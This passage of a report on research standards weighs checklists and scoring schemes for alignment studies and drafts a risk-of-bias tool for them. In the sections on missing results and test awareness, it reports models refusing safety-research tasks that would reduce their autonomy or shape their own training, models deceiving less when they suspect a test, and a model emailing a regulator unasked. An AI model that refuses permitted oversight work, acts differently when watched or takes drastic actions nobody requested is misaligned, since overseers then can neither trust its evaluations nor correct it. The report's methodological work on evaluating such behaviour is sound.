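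The item on statistical uncertainty is the most useful one for an efficacy claim. Authors can answer "yes" if the results behind their main claims come with error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests. Under the guidelines, which *To Align or Not To Align* (2026) reprints, they should also state which source of variation the error bars capture, such as the model's random starting values or the split between training and test data. The team in the invented deception study should therefore say that its interval captured variation from the choice of prompts but not between training runs. But no item requires the team to say whether the grader knew which model had written each answer.

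It is hard to tell how much the checklist has changed what authors report. In *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) used language models to look for seven kinds of information, such as code, data and hardware, in 56,800 papers from NeurIPS and four other leading conferences. The share of empirical papers with open code rose from 13% in 2014 to 69% in 2024, but it was already rising by about four percentage points a year before any of the five conferences had a checklist. For each kind of information at each conference, they compared the trend before and after the conference introduced a checklist (or, in one case, an optional statement). Only 15 of the 35 trends were steeper afterwards, fewer than the 17 or 18 expected by chance.

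That comparison may understate the effect of checklists. A trend has to flatten once nearly everyone complies, and 91% of papers used open datasets by 2024. One conference introduced its checklist in 2023, so its later trend covers only two years. At NeurIPS, which has had a checklist the longest, five of the seven trends were steeper afterwards. The biggest change was in the share of papers giving hardware details, which grew by 0.8 percentage points a year before the checklist and 11.7 after it. Naming the hardware takes one sentence, so this resembles the trial of the ARRIVE checklist for animal experiments, in which descriptions of how the animals were kept improved but descriptions of blinding did not.

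Papers that promise code don't always provide it. *Position* (2026), a study of code links in papers from NeurIPS and four other conferences, found code for about half of the papers, and many of the links no longer worked. It cites another survey of papers from 2024 that put the figure at 20%. The three estimates cover different years and conferences and count different things, but the gap between 69% and 20% is a reason to be careful with any single estimate.

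Checklist answers can be careless. *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (Jinnath and Zhao, 2026) analysed a similar checklist from EMNLP 2025, a language processing conference that published the answers for all its accepted papers. In the main track, 281 of 1,809 checklists (15.5%) contained at least one contradiction. For example, some authors said they had used no datasets or other research materials, then said they had documented them. When authors answered "no", 44.9% of their justifications were empty or no longer than ten words. Length is a crude measure, since a short answer such as "we collected no personal data" may be all that a question needs. Jinnath and Zhao also found that some authors answered the question about potential risks by citing a section that discussed only technical limitations, which a reader would have to open the paper to notice.

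*Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (2024) describes a test at NeurIPS 2024 in which the organisers used a language model to compare authors' checklist answers with their papers and point out discrepancies. This could catch a "yes" about error bars in a paper that has none, but it can't establish that the authors calculated the error bars correctly or ran the experiment as described. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) raises this objection against self-reported checklists in general.

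### Standards for tests of AI models

Companies often release a large AI model with a report that covers tests for dangerous abilities. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts from government, academia, civil society and AI companies, then drew up *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for what these reports should disclose about tests of chemical and biological capabilities.

STREAM covers grading in much more detail than the NeurIPS checklist does. If a language model scores the answers, the report should name that model, describe how it graded them, and state whether anyone compared its scores with those of people or other automatic graders. If people score the answers, the report should describe them and give their level of agreement. Developers should also report the exact version of the model they tested, the safety measures that were active, the number of runs, and the uncertainty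 in the result. Another item covers what evidence would prove their conclusions wrong and whether they registered this in advance.

An alignment paper could adopt most of these items. But STREAM covers what a model can do, usually compared with human performance. It has no item on whether two models differ only in the method under test, or whether the grader could tell them apart. McCaslin and colleagues also state that it addresses the quality of reporting, not of the evaluations.

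In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) focus on the circumstances of an evaluation. Their template covers who the evaluators were, what they tested and how, what access they had to the model, who chose and paid them, and who reviewed their work. They scored 20 reports on leading AI systems, published between 2023 and 2025, from 0 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive). The reports averaged 1.25 for describing the scope of the evaluation, 0.35 for the evaluators' access and resources, and 0.15 for how the evaluators were chosen and paid. The scores measure only disclosure, so a report that said nobody had reviewed the evaluation, and justified this, would get a 2 for review.

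In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) studied reporting on a much larger scale, building a public database of about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure, the record lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test, such as the maximum length of an answer. 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark had results from only one party. When several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 cases. Because settings are missing, readers often can't tell whether a different setup explains the gap.

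Reuel and colleagues also report that the median benchmark had 10.7% of the documentation in their scheme. This figure probably understates how much benchmark creators publish. The database takes much of its documentation from cards that another system generates automatically, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had one, so the median benchmark probably had no card. Some of the missing test settings may also appear in papers that the database doesn't draw on. Their system shows readers what is missing, but it gives no grades and has no pass mark.

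### Trials of AI's effect on people

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) covers how researchers conduct a study as well as how they report it. Its 33 guidelines are for trials that randomly give some people access to an AI system and measure how well they then perform a task. They rest on five principles, of which the first four concern whether a study supports its conclusion:

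- **Construct validity:** the outcome measures what the researchers say it measures. Faster coding, for instance, may not mean better coding.
- **Internal validity:** the AI system caused the difference. This fails if people in the control group secretly use a chatbot, or if the developer updates the model halfway through.
- **External validity:** the result holds for the people, tasks and systems that the researchers claim it covers.
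- **Statistical conclusion validity:** the data are strong enough. The guidelines set a threshold of p < 0.005 for new causal claims, ten times stricter than the usual 0.05.
- **Transparency, repeatability and verification:** others can see what the researchers did and check it.

Reviewers can use the guidelines to appraise a finished study. Under the framework, strength in one kind of validity can't offset weakness in another, which is also why RoB 2 doesn't add up points. One of the framework's tests would work for alignment papers with little change. A reviewer tries to rewrite the paper's claim as a sentence that names the population and task, the comparison, the size of the effect with its interval, and the period studied. If the claim doesn't fit this form, the researchers have probably gone beyond their evidence.

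These guidelines are closer to a risk-of-bias tool than the other four instruments are, but they cover trials with human participants. An alignment study applies a training method to a model, so much of the advice, such as recording how familiar participants are with AI, doesn't apply. Nobody has yet tested whether studies that follow the guidelines are better.

| Instrument | What it covers | Who applies it | Disclosure or conduct? | Can it judge a claim that an alignment method works? |
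|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS checklist | Any paper submitted to the conference | Authors | Mainly disclosure | No |
| STREAM | Chemical and biological tests in model reports | Developers, or outsiders grading their reports | Disclosure | No, but its items on grading would be useful |
| Audit Cards | The circumstances of an evaluation | Evaluators | Disclosure | No |
| Evaluation Cards | Published benchmark results | Software that draws on public sources | Disclosure, and whether reported scores agree | No |
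| The 33 guidelines | Randomised trials of AI's effect on people | Researchers and reviewers | Both | No, but its questions about cause and effect would be useful |

### ECAISA's principles, tiers and disclosure ladder

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that alignment research needs stricter standards than the rest of AI research. Most AI papers show what a system can do and report its average performance, but alignment researchers need to show that a system won't do certain things, even when someone tries to make it do them, and rare failures matter most. A model may also hide bad behaviour during a test, so passing is weaker evidence of safety than it would be for an aircraft part.

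Navaie proposes the Epistemic Code for AI Safety and Alignment (ECAISA), which has eight principles. An assessor scores a paper on each principle as 0 (absent), 1 (partial) or 2 (meets the threshold). The assessor may use only the paper, its appendices and the material it links to, and chooses the lower score when in doubt.

| Principle | What a paper needs for a score of 2 |
|---|---|
| 1. Transparency | Enough code, data and evaluation material for others to scrutinise the work, or a documented plan for whatever the authors withhold |
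| 2. Full reporting | Failures and null results, all funding and conflicts of interest, any special access to models, and a public channel for corrections |
| 3. Evidence-proportional claims | Clear measures and baselines that match the claim, enough experimental detail, and at least one test of robustness |
| 4. Independent verification | Another team's replication or attempt to break the result, or a release package designed for such attempts |
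| 5. Artefact stewardship | Permanent, versioned copies of code and data, with a licence and someone responsible for them |
| 6. Red-teaming | Organised attacks on the system, with a stated threat model and a report of successes and failures |
| 7. Uncertainty accounting | A structured list of assumptions, unknowns and possible failures, and a statement of the remaining risk |
| 8. Decision relevance | What the result does and doesn't imply, and when decision-makers should rely on it |

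ECAISA sorts claims into four tiers according to what depends on them, and only the top tier has to meet all eight principles. Exploratory work (T0) needs little more than clearly labelled conjectures, a simple list of uncertainties and a conflict-of-interest statement. Empirical claims that steer further research (T1) need an analysis plan, full reporting and a package that lets others replicate the work. A claim that a method reduces catastrophic or deceptive failures (T2) also needs independent replication or adversarial verification, a red-team report and an audit of uncertainty. The top tier (T3) covers claims used to justify releasing a model or to make policy.

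The invented deception study would be in T2, but it would move to T3 if a company later cited it as a reason to release a model. The authors may not foresee that, and by then it would be too late to write an analysis plan. A team that thinks a company might rely on its result would therefore have to follow the T3 rules from the start.

Some alignment research produces material that would be dangerous to publish. If a team finds prompts that still get weapon instructions out of a model after safety training, readers need to know that such prompts exist but not what they are. ECAISA deals with this through a disclosure ladder:

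| Level | What the authors release |
|---|---|
| L0, public | Code, data, the evaluation procedure and results |
| L1, redacted | The same, without dangerous prompts, model weights or details of attacks |
| L2, controlled access | The sensitive material, but only to vetted outsiders who agree to conditions |
| L3, delayed | A public notice that the material exists and why it is secret, with release once the risk has fallen |

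A committee decides what to withhold. It includes the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study and an outside expert, although a company's own safety team can sometimes take the expert's place. The committee records who might misuse the material, how much harm they could do, whether redaction would be enough, which level applies and when to reconsider. Its members sign a public log, and outsiders can challenge the decision before a new committee. A paper can therefore score 2 for transparency without publishing its sensitive material. STREAM instead has an independent body examine the hidden details and put a statement in the report, so ordinary readers get an outsider's opinion straight away, while the ladder lets qualified outsiders form their own.

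### The audit of eight papers

Navaie tested the scoring on eight well-known papers published between 2017 and 2023. Four of them, including OpenAI's InstructGPT and Anthropic's Constitutional AI, are about training models with human feedback or similar signals. Two are about red-teaming and safety evaluation, one is about the internal workings of language models, and one is about making neural networks robust to deliberately misleading inputs. The last column below is the average over all eight papers, calculated from Navaie's group averages.

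| Principle | Human feedback (4 papers) | Red-teaming (2) | Internal workings (1) | Robustness (1) | All 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Transparency | 0.75 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.63 |
| 2. Full reporting | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3. Evidence-proportional claims | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4. Independent verification | 0.75 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.63 |
| 5. Artefact stewardship | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.38 |
| 6. Red-teaming | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
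| 7. Uncertainty accounting | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8. Decision relevance | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Navaie writes that independent verification and uncertainty accounting score near zero in every group. That is wrong for independent verification, which averages zero only in the red-teaming group. Its overall average of 0.63 ties with transparency for third place among the eight principles. The two principles that score zero in every group are full reporting and uncertainty accounting.

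The underlying point about verification may still be right, because a score of 1 means that the authors checked their own work thoroughly but nobody outside the team did. The four human feedback papers averaged 0.75, so their scores add up to 3 and at most one of them can have scored 2. None of the other four papers scored more than 1. At least seven of the eight papers therefore fell short of the threshold for independent verification, even though their average score was well above zero.

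The two rows of zeros are harder to interpret. Full reporting is scored separately for results, conflicts of interest and corrections, and the codebook has no rule for combining the three scores. If the lowest score becomes the overall score, a paper without a public channel for corrections gets a zero even if it reports its results completely. For uncertainty accounting, the codebook assigns a 1 to papers that discuss their uncertainties in an unstructured way. It would be surprising if none of eight influential papers did that, so Navaie may have applied the rule more strictly than the codebook describes.

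The red-teaming scores have a different problem, which is that the scoring rules don't match the sixth principle as Navaie first states it. That principle is that researchers should invite critics to attack their *study* and publish the critique with the paper. The rules instead give credit for attacking an *AI system*. Red-teaming papers involve such attacks by definition, so their average of 1.5 doesn't show that their studies faced more criticism than others.

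A second person scored three of the papers on all eight principles, which gave 24 pairs of scores. The two assessors agreed on 20 of them, and the weighted kappa, which counts a disagreement between 0 and 2 as four times as serious as one between neighbouring scores, was 0.79. That kappa is far above the 0.16 that researchers found for overall RoB 2 ratings, but the RoB 2 study covered 70 trials, and Navaie accepts that three papers are too few to validate an instrument.

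The calculation also pools all eight principles, which can make agreement look better than it is. Every paper scored 0 on full reporting and uncertainty accounting, and apparently 1 on evidence-proportional claims and decision relevance. Two assessors could agree on all 12 of those pairs of scores just by knowing how papers usually score on each principle. If all four disagreements were among the other 12 pairs, the assessors agreed on only two thirds of the scores that distinguished one paper from another.

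The sample would limit the conclusions even if every score were right. Navaie chose the papers as illustrations, scored most of them alone and presents the audit only as a test of whether the scoring is feasible. The newest paper dates from 2023, so the results are weak evidence of how researchers work in 2026. Only the four human feedback papers evaluate alignment methods, if alignment means training a model to behave as intended.

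### Why none in ten can still mean one in four

Navaie also reports a pilot that checked ten other alignment papers against five yes-or-no markers. Nine papers discussed their limitations in substance, four reported worst-case or adversarial tests, one met the marker for transparency, and one met the marker for complete reporting. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its main claim (95% interval 0% to 27.8%).

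The usual formula for a confidence interval fails here. It takes the standard error from the observed share, and with none in ten that is √(0 × 1 / 10) = 0, so the interval would have no width. Navaie uses Wilson's method, which looks for the largest true share, *p*, that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed one, taking the standard error from *p* itself:

p − 0 = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / 10)

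Squaring both sides and dividing by p gives:

p = 0.384 × (1 − p)

p = 0.384 / 1.384 ≈ 0.278

To check that this limit is reasonable, suppose that 27.8% of all alignment papers had independent verification. The chance that ten papers picked at random would all lack it is 0.722¹⁰, or about 4%, which is unlikely but possible. If Navaie's planned sample of at least 30 papers also included none with independent verification, the same formula would lower the upper limit to about 11%.

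Navaie concludes that independent verification "cannot be common in alignment research". But the interval implies that more than a quarter of papers might have it, which is arguably not rare. The interval also accounts only for chance in which papers were sampled, not for scoring mistakes. Navaie scored all ten papers alone while arguing that the field lacks independent verification, much as the unblinded neurologists assessed patients whose treatment they knew. Scoring this marker probably leaves less room for opinion than a neurological examination, and the planned study will have a second coder, which should help.

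More basically, the marker covers only verification mentioned in the paper itself. Other teams usually replicate a result after it is published, so the original paper can't cite their work. In medicine, too, confirmation of a drug trial normally comes from a second trial with its own report. The pilot suggests that alignment researchers seldom get outsiders to test a claim before they publish it. Finding out how often anyone tests it later would require a search of the papers that cite the original.

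### Disclosure and conduct in one score

ECAISA assesses both disclosure and conduct, which medicine divides between CONSORT and RoB 2. Its principles cover disclosures such as publishing code and naming funders, and practices such as red-teaming a model and getting another team to repeat the experiment. Several principles mix the two, and the rule about choosing the lower score treats any safeguard a paper doesn't mention as absent. Under this rule, the cancer trials that concealed allocation properly but didn't report it would have lost points. Navaie does at least report the principles separately, without adding them into a total.

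If a team writes that nobody outside it has checked the result, and explains why, Audit Cards would give full marks for the disclosure, while ECAISA would give at most a 1. Both scores make sense for their purposes, but a reader who saw only a number between 0 and 2 couldn't tell which purpose it served.

ECAISA also scores papers, whereas RoB 2 judges individual results, and ECAISA's questions are too general to catch many of the flaws that could produce a false result. Suppose the team in the deception study publishes its code, data and instructions to the grader. A second team runs the same code and finds the same drop in deceptive answers, from 20% to 12%. The paper could now score 2 for transparency and for independent verification. But both teams told the grader which model had written each answer, so the second team would have reproduced any bias this caused. An outside team trying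 to disprove the claim might well notice the problem, but the scoring rules contain no instruction for that team or the assessor to check for it.

Conversely, a company might train two copies of a model identically except for the alignment method and hide from the grader which copy wrote each answer, but release no code or data and give no plan for sharing them. The study would probably score 0 for transparency and at most 1 for independent verification. Outsiders couldn't check any of it, so they would have good reason to want more evidence. But the study would be better protected against distortion by the grader's expectations.

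## What would a risk-of-bias tool for alignment methods ask?

A tool modelled on RoB 2 would judge one comparison between models at a time and ask about specific flaws, such as graders knowing which model produced each output. The draft below is original to this report, and nobody has tested it. *RoB 2*, by contrast, went through two development meetings and two rounds of piloting before its designers posted a complete draft, and they kept revising the wording for three more years.

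The draft keeps RoB 2's answer options, its three ratings and its rule that the worst-rated domain generally sets the overall rating. An assessor would first write down the two arms, the outcome and the exact figures, such as 20% deceptive answers in one arm and 12% in the other.

| Domain | Clinical counterpart | Draft signalling questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Comparability of the arms | Randomisation process | 1.1 Did both arms start from the same version of the same model? 1.2 Apart from the method, did they get the same data, compute and other training? 1.3 If the baseline is a rival method, did the team tune it as thoroughly? 1.4 Did each arm include several training runs with different random seeds? |
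| 2. Departures from the stated method | Deviations from intended interventions | 2.1 Did either arm get training that the paper doesn't describe? 2.2 Could test prompts, or close copies of them, have been in the training data? 2.3 Did the models or the software around them change during the study? |
| 3. Missing results | Missing outcome data | 3.1 Does the result include every training run and every test prompt? 3.2 If not, could the missing results differ from the rest? 3.3 Did the team decide in advance how to count refusals? |
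| 4. Measurement | Measurement of the outcome | 4.1 Did both arms face the same test? 4.2 Could the grader tell which arm an answer came from? 4.3 Is the grader more closely related to one arm than to the other? 4.4 Could one arm recognise the test more often than the other? |
| 5. Selection of the reported result | Selection of the reported result | 5.1 Did the team fix the checkpoint, metric and test set before seeing results? 5.2 If not, does the reported score come from data that played no part in the choice? 5.3 Could the team have picked this figure from several ways of counting the same answers? |

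A random seed is the number that determines the random choices in a training run, and a checkpoint is a copy of a model saved at some point during training.

### Were the models alike apart from the method?

An alignment team can make its trial arms identical at the start by training copies of one model in different ways. Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, compared PPO, DPO, ORPO and KTO, four methods that train a model on judgements of which answers are good. They applied all four to the same checkpoint and used the same mix of instruction and safety data, so neither the starting model nor the data can explain a difference between the resulting models. Comparing any of these models with the original checkpoint would be less informative, because the extra data they had seen might have helped whatever the method.

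Unequal compute can also change a conclusion. This problem affects methods for testing models as well as alignment methods, as in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026). In these audits, one language model (the auditor) builds a simulated situation around the model under test and looks for misbehaviour. The paper's technique makes the auditor draft several versions of each step, revise them to look more like real use, and continue with the most realistic. This brought out more concerning behaviour than an ordinary audit in three of four models.

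The new technique also used far more compute than the ordinary auditor. When the researchers gave the ordinary auditor a similar amount of compute (235 turns instead of 30) and let it try several approaches, its most concerning attempt scored higher than the new technique on all three models they checked. The new technique still produced more realistic audits. A team that had run only the 30-turn baseline could have credited the technique with finding misbehaviour that the ordinary auditor would also have found with more compute.

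Question 1.3, on tuning, goes beyond what Cochrane would call bias. *Tool for Addressing Conflicts of Interest in Trials (TACIT)* (Lundh and Hróbjartsson, 2019) quotes Cochrane's 2011 handbook, which told reviewers not to count a very low dose of the comparison drug as a risk of bias. The new drug may really beat that dose, so the comparison is valid for that dose. By the same reasoning, a carefully tuned method really does beat a badly tuned rival. But the paper will probably claim that the method itself is better, and the reader can't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the tuning. The question doesn't apply when the baseline is the untreated model.

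Allocation concealment, which is part of the clinical domain, has little use here because nobody can steer a healthier copy of a model into the preferred arm. The number of models is a bigger problem. An alignment study may have only one model in each arm, however many prompts that model answers, whereas a clinical trial may have hundreds of patients in each.

Suppose that repeating the training with new seeds would change a model's deception rate by a typical 3 points. In the invented deception study, the standard error from the choice of prompts was 2.6 points. With one run per arm, the full standard error of the difference is:

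√(2.6² + 3² + 3²) ≈ 5.0 points

The 95% interval around the 8-point difference then runs from about −2 to 18, so it no longer excludes zero. Strictly, this is imprecision, not bias. The draft includes question 1.4 because a reader with one run per arm can't tell the method's effect from chance variation between runs, but a "no" should lead to "some concerns" at most. This variation becomes a source of bias if the team trained several models and reported only the best, which domain 5 covers.

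### Did the models get the training that the paper describes?

In a trial, patients may stop taking a drug or get it from somewhere else. A model can't do either, so RoB 2's distinction between the effect of assignment and the effect of adhering mostly disappears. The remaining departures come from the research team, such as an unreported extra round of training or test material that ends up in the training data.

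A leak has a modest effect if it is small but can decide the result if it is large. Suppose that 40 of the 400 test prompts were in the treated model's training data with honest answers, and that the model learned all 40. If it still deceives 20% of the time on the other 360, it gives 72 deceptive answers and scores 18%. If half the prompts had leaked, it would score 10%, despite being no more honest on the prompts it hadn't trained on. This example is hypothetical and doesn't show how often leaks happen.

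Close copies are harder to rule out than exact ones. Janiak and colleagues trained their models on a safety dataset by Ji and colleagues and used an earlier dataset, also by Ji and colleagues, as one of their tests on unfamiliar data. An assessor would want to check whether the two datasets share prompts. Searching for identical text would miss reworded prompts. If a developer keeps its training data secret, the assessor may have to answer "no information".

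Question 2.3 concerns timing. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends pinning the model version so that an update can't alter the treatment during the trial. A similar problem could arise if an alignment team tested its baseline in March and its treated model in June, through a service whose safety filter changed in between.

### Which results are missing?

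The reasons for missing results matter in an alignment study, as they do in a trial. A study can lose results when a training run collapses, the model under test refuses a prompt, or the grader can't or won't score an answer.

Leaving out collapsed runs is like leaving out patients who stopped taking a drug because of side effects. If three of ten runs of a new method collapse and the paper averages only the other seven, the average measures how the method performs when it works. A developer deciding whether to use the method needs the results of all ten runs.

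Refusals are harder to handle. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute of whether four models would sabotage safety research when acting as research assistants. The researchers confirmed no instances of sabotage, but two of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5, frequently refused the work. The refused tasks were often meant to reduce models' autonomy or contributed to the model's own training. Refusals were therefore concentrated where a model might have had a reason to sabotage, so the completed tasks were probably less likely to provoke sabotage than the full set the researchers had designed.

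How a team counts refusals can change its result. In a hypothetical example, the baseline model answers all 400 prompts, 80 of them deceptively. The treated model refuses 100 prompts and answers 36 of the other 300 deceptively.

| How the team counts the 100 refusals | Treated model | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| As honest answers | 36/400 = 9% | 20% |
| Not at all | 36/300 = 12% | 20% |
| As deceptions the refusals prevented anyone from seeing | 136/400 = 34% | 20% |

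The last row is a worst case and almost certainly too harsh. But a refusal, unlike a missed hospital visit, is something the model did, and it may be what the developers wanted. No single way of counting refusals is right for every claim, so question 3.3 is whether the team chose one in advance.

A grader's refusals are true missing data. Ahlqvist and colleagues lost up to two of 50 audits this way in part of their study, too few to matter much. The loss would be more worrying if graders refused to score the most harmful answers and one arm produced more of them. The researchers also dropped 32 of 181 test scenarios before starting, some because they triggered content filters. Exclusions like these narrow what the result covers, but they don't bias the comparison because they affect every arm alike.

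Alignment teams have less excuse for missing data than clinical trial teams, who have to guess the outcomes of most patients who go missing. An alignment team can often rerun a prompt or use a different grader.

### Could the measurement favour one arm?

This domain has the strongest recent evidence. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) describes a test close to the case where a grader knows which method produced each output and the method has no effect. Language-model graders compared two summaries written by the same model, one labelled as a language model's work and the other as an older machine-learning system's. Neither summary had an advantage from its origin, yet the labels shifted 29% to 51% of the probability in the verdicts towards the favoured summary. With one kind of step-by-step reasoning, the shift was larger for every grader and reached 71%. The graders were open models from the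 Gemma, Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Zephyr families, so the shift may be smaller in the strongest models of late 2026.

Newer graders are still biased. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reports twelve tests of grader bias. Averaged over the tests, the median of five 2026 language models changed 9.7 of every 100 verdicts beyond what chance would produce, compared with 8.7 for GPT-4o, from 2024. When a grader is very consistent, even a few changed verdicts are statistically significant, so the researchers counted a bias only above a set margin, much as RoB 2 asks about *material* bias. The median 2026 grader was biased in six tests with a margin of 2 points and in three with a margin of 10. The direction of the bias also varied. An answer's share of the verdicts fell by 68 percentage points when it carried one cue and rose by 7 when it carried another. An assessor who learns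 that a grader saw a cue therefore shouldn't assume that the cue helped the treated model.

A grader's written reasons are a poor way to check whether a label influenced its verdict. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), graders preferred answers labelled as human to those labelled as a language model's, and preferred those labelled as an expert's most of all, but they hardly ever mentioned the label when explaining their verdicts. Question 4.2 therefore concerns what the grader could see, regardless of the reasons it gave.

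*Context Over Content* (2026) found a similar silence when graders were told that low scores would have consequences for the model they were grading. The share of answers they called unsafe fell by 2.5 to 3.5 percentage points on average. In the worst case, it fell from 33.1% to 23.3% when the grader was told that low scores would lead to the model's decommissioning.

A lenient grader, like a faulty blood pressure gauge, can create a false effect only if its error differs between the arms. For instance, it might be more lenient with the treated model if it has been told that only that model will be withdrawn for failing. If the grader misses a quarter of the deceptions in both arms, true deception rates of 20% and 12% are measured as 15% and 9%, so the difference shrinks from 8 points to 6.

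Blinding a grader is usually much easier than blinding a doctor, because the team can delete the labels. But a method may leave a recognisable style that reveals which model was treated, just as a dry mouth can reveal which patients took a drug. A grader that sees no labels can also be biased towards models that share its origins. *Preference Leakage* (2025) measured how much graders favoured "student" models trained on text from models related to the grader. The favouritism score averaged 19.3% when the model that wrote the training text was descended from the grader and the student had trained on the same instructions. It averaged 8.9% when the writer and the grader came from the same model series, and 2.8% when they came from different series. Developers often train a model on another model's answers, so a treated model could be related to the grader when the baseline is not.

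Automated testing can also give the arms different tests under the same name, which is why the draft includes question 4.1. Souly and colleagues had a language model play the user and the computer system, and it sometimes made harmless tasks more provocative. It changed a task about improving a model's mathematics into one about making models solve homework problems rather than teach, which some models refused. Ahlqvist and colleagues found that their audits of GPT-5.5 drifted furthest from the intended scenarios. In those audits, GPT-5.5 also gave the auditor feedback on realism, and it considered the scenario's purpose in only about 9% of its comments, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8. When Opus 4.8 gave the feedback instead, the audits stayed closer to their instructions.

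### Does one model recognise the test more often?

Patients in a trial have normally agreed to take part, so those in both arms know they are being studied. Models differ in how often they detect that they are being tested. Across the scenarios that Souly and colleagues used, the Opus 4.5 preview mentioned the possibility of a test in 12.7% of cases without reasoning and 17.1% with reasoning. Sonnet 4.5 did so in 26.5% and 36.3% of cases, respectively.

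In an invented example, two models deceive on 20% of the prompts they don't classify as likely tests and on none of the prompts they do. The baseline model classifies 10% of prompts as likely tests. The treated model classifies 40% that way because it was trained on prompts that resemble the test.

baseline = 0.90 × 20% = 18%

treated model = 0.60 × 20% = 12%

The method seems to remove a third of the deception, although the two models would behave identically wherever neither suspected a test.

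An assessor can't assume that a more obvious test makes every model look safer. When Ahlqvist and colleagues made their audits more realistic, concerning behaviour rose in Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash but fell in GPT-5.5. Much of GPT-5.5's concerning behaviour in ordinary audits was drastic action nobody had asked for, such as emailing a regulator, and the realistic audits left out the situations that prompted it.

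Question 4.4 is hard to answer because a model can suspect it is being tested without saying so. Ahlqvist and colleagues treat unprompted remarks about being tested as a lower bound on awareness. They also ask a model which of two transcripts comes from a test, and treat its success rate as nearer an upper bound, since the model might not have considered the possibility of a test unprompted. A paper that reports both figures for each arm would allow a reasonable judgement.

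### Did the team choose the figure after seeing it?

Sterne (2013), in *Why the Cochrane risk of bias tool should not include funding source*, gives draft questions from the tool that became ROBINS-I. The questions are about whether researchers could have picked an estimate from several measurements, analyses or subgroups, or noticed it while exploring many associations. An alignment team may likewise have several metrics, ways of handling refusals and categories of prompt to choose from.

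Researchers can sometimes choose how to count a behaviour. Souly and colleagues let their tester go back and try a different approach, so one scenario could have several branches. Suppose a model mentions being tested in the first two branches of a scenario but not in the third. Its awareness rate for that scenario is 100% if the researchers count a mention in any branch, 0% if they count only the last branch, and 67% if they average the branches. Souly and colleagues measured all three separately. If a team calculated all three and published only the lowest, its result would be at high risk of bias.

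Choosing a checkpoint has no clinical equivalent, because there is only one version of each treated patient. Keeping the best checkpoint is sensible for a developer and may be part of the method, but it becomes a problem when the team reports the same score it used to choose. Ahlqvist and colleagues chose the most realistic branch of each long audit by comparing branches with one set of real transcripts, then scored the chosen branch against another set, which would earn them credit under question 5.2.

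### How a useless method can show an 8-point benefit

Suppose the method in the invented deception study has no effect, so both models deceive on 20% of prompts. The grader isn't blinded to which model it is scoring, and it misses a quarter of the treated model's deceptions. The team tests ten checkpoints of the treated model on 400 prompts each and reports the lowest measured deception rate.

average measured rate = 0.20 × 0.75 = 15%

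standard error = √(0.15 × 0.85 / 400) ≈ 1.8 points

On average, the lowest of ten independent scores is about 1.54 standard errors below their mean:

expected reported rate = 15 − 1.54 × 1.8 ≈ 12%

With the baseline at 20%, these are the figures the study reported. The two flaws contribute differently:

| | One checkpoint, chosen in advance | Best of ten |
|---|---|---|
| **Blinded grader** | 20% | about 17% |
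| **Informed grader** | 15% | about 12% |

The calculation assumes that the errors in the ten scores are independent. If the checkpoints all answer the same prompts, a set that happens to be favorable improves all their scores, so picking the best checkpoint gives less of an advantage. With a correlation of 0.5 between the scores, the expected figure would be about 13%.

A larger test would remove most of the bias from choosing the best-scoring checkpoint, but none of the bias from the informed grader. With 40,000 prompts, the standard error falls to 0.18 points and the best of ten checkpoints averages 14.7%. The checkpoint bias is unusual because it pushes the result in one direction but shrinks as the test grows. Testing the chosen checkpoint on new prompts would correct it even in a small study, though the rate measured by the informed grader would still be about 15%.

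Checking the grader against people might not reveal the problem. Janiak and colleagues had people check 1,920 question-answer pairs, and their grader agreed with the human safety labels in 98.4% of cases. That check is useful, but overall agreement can be high even when the grader's errors all fall in one arm. In the invented study with one checkpoint, each model deceives 80 times in 400 answers. The grader misses 20 of the treated model's deceptions and gets everything else right, so it agrees with a perfect human assessor on 780 of 800 answers, or 97.5%. Those 20 mistakes create the whole 5-point benefit. A validation study needs to report agreement separately for each arm.

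### Why a fair comparison can still use the wrong test

A comparison is biased if it gives the wrong answer about the models tested. An unbiased comparison can still be unrepresentative if the test conditions differ from those in which the models will be used. Suppose a blinded grader finds fewer deceptive answers from the treated model on 400 short quiz questions. The result could be unbiased and still be weak evidence about an agent that spends a week working on a company's accounts. A test that used data from real work would be representative, but the comparison would be biased if the grader knew which model gave each answer.

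Combining internal and external validity in one rating would hide which problem a study has, and the two problems need different remedies. Blinding can address a grader's bias, but a study whose quiz questions don't resemble accounting needs more realistic tasks. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* also keeps the two kinds of validity separate, and advises treating a single study as evidence about one specific configuration.

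An assessor using the draft would therefore make a separate judgement about generalisation. It would cover what use of the model the claim is about, how the test differs from that use, and whether the effect holds on prompts unlike those in training. Janiak and colleagues offer one way to measure the last of these. For each method, they calculate the share of answers that the grader considers at least as good as a reference answer, and then:

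generalisation gap = share on familiar test sets − share on unfamiliar test sets

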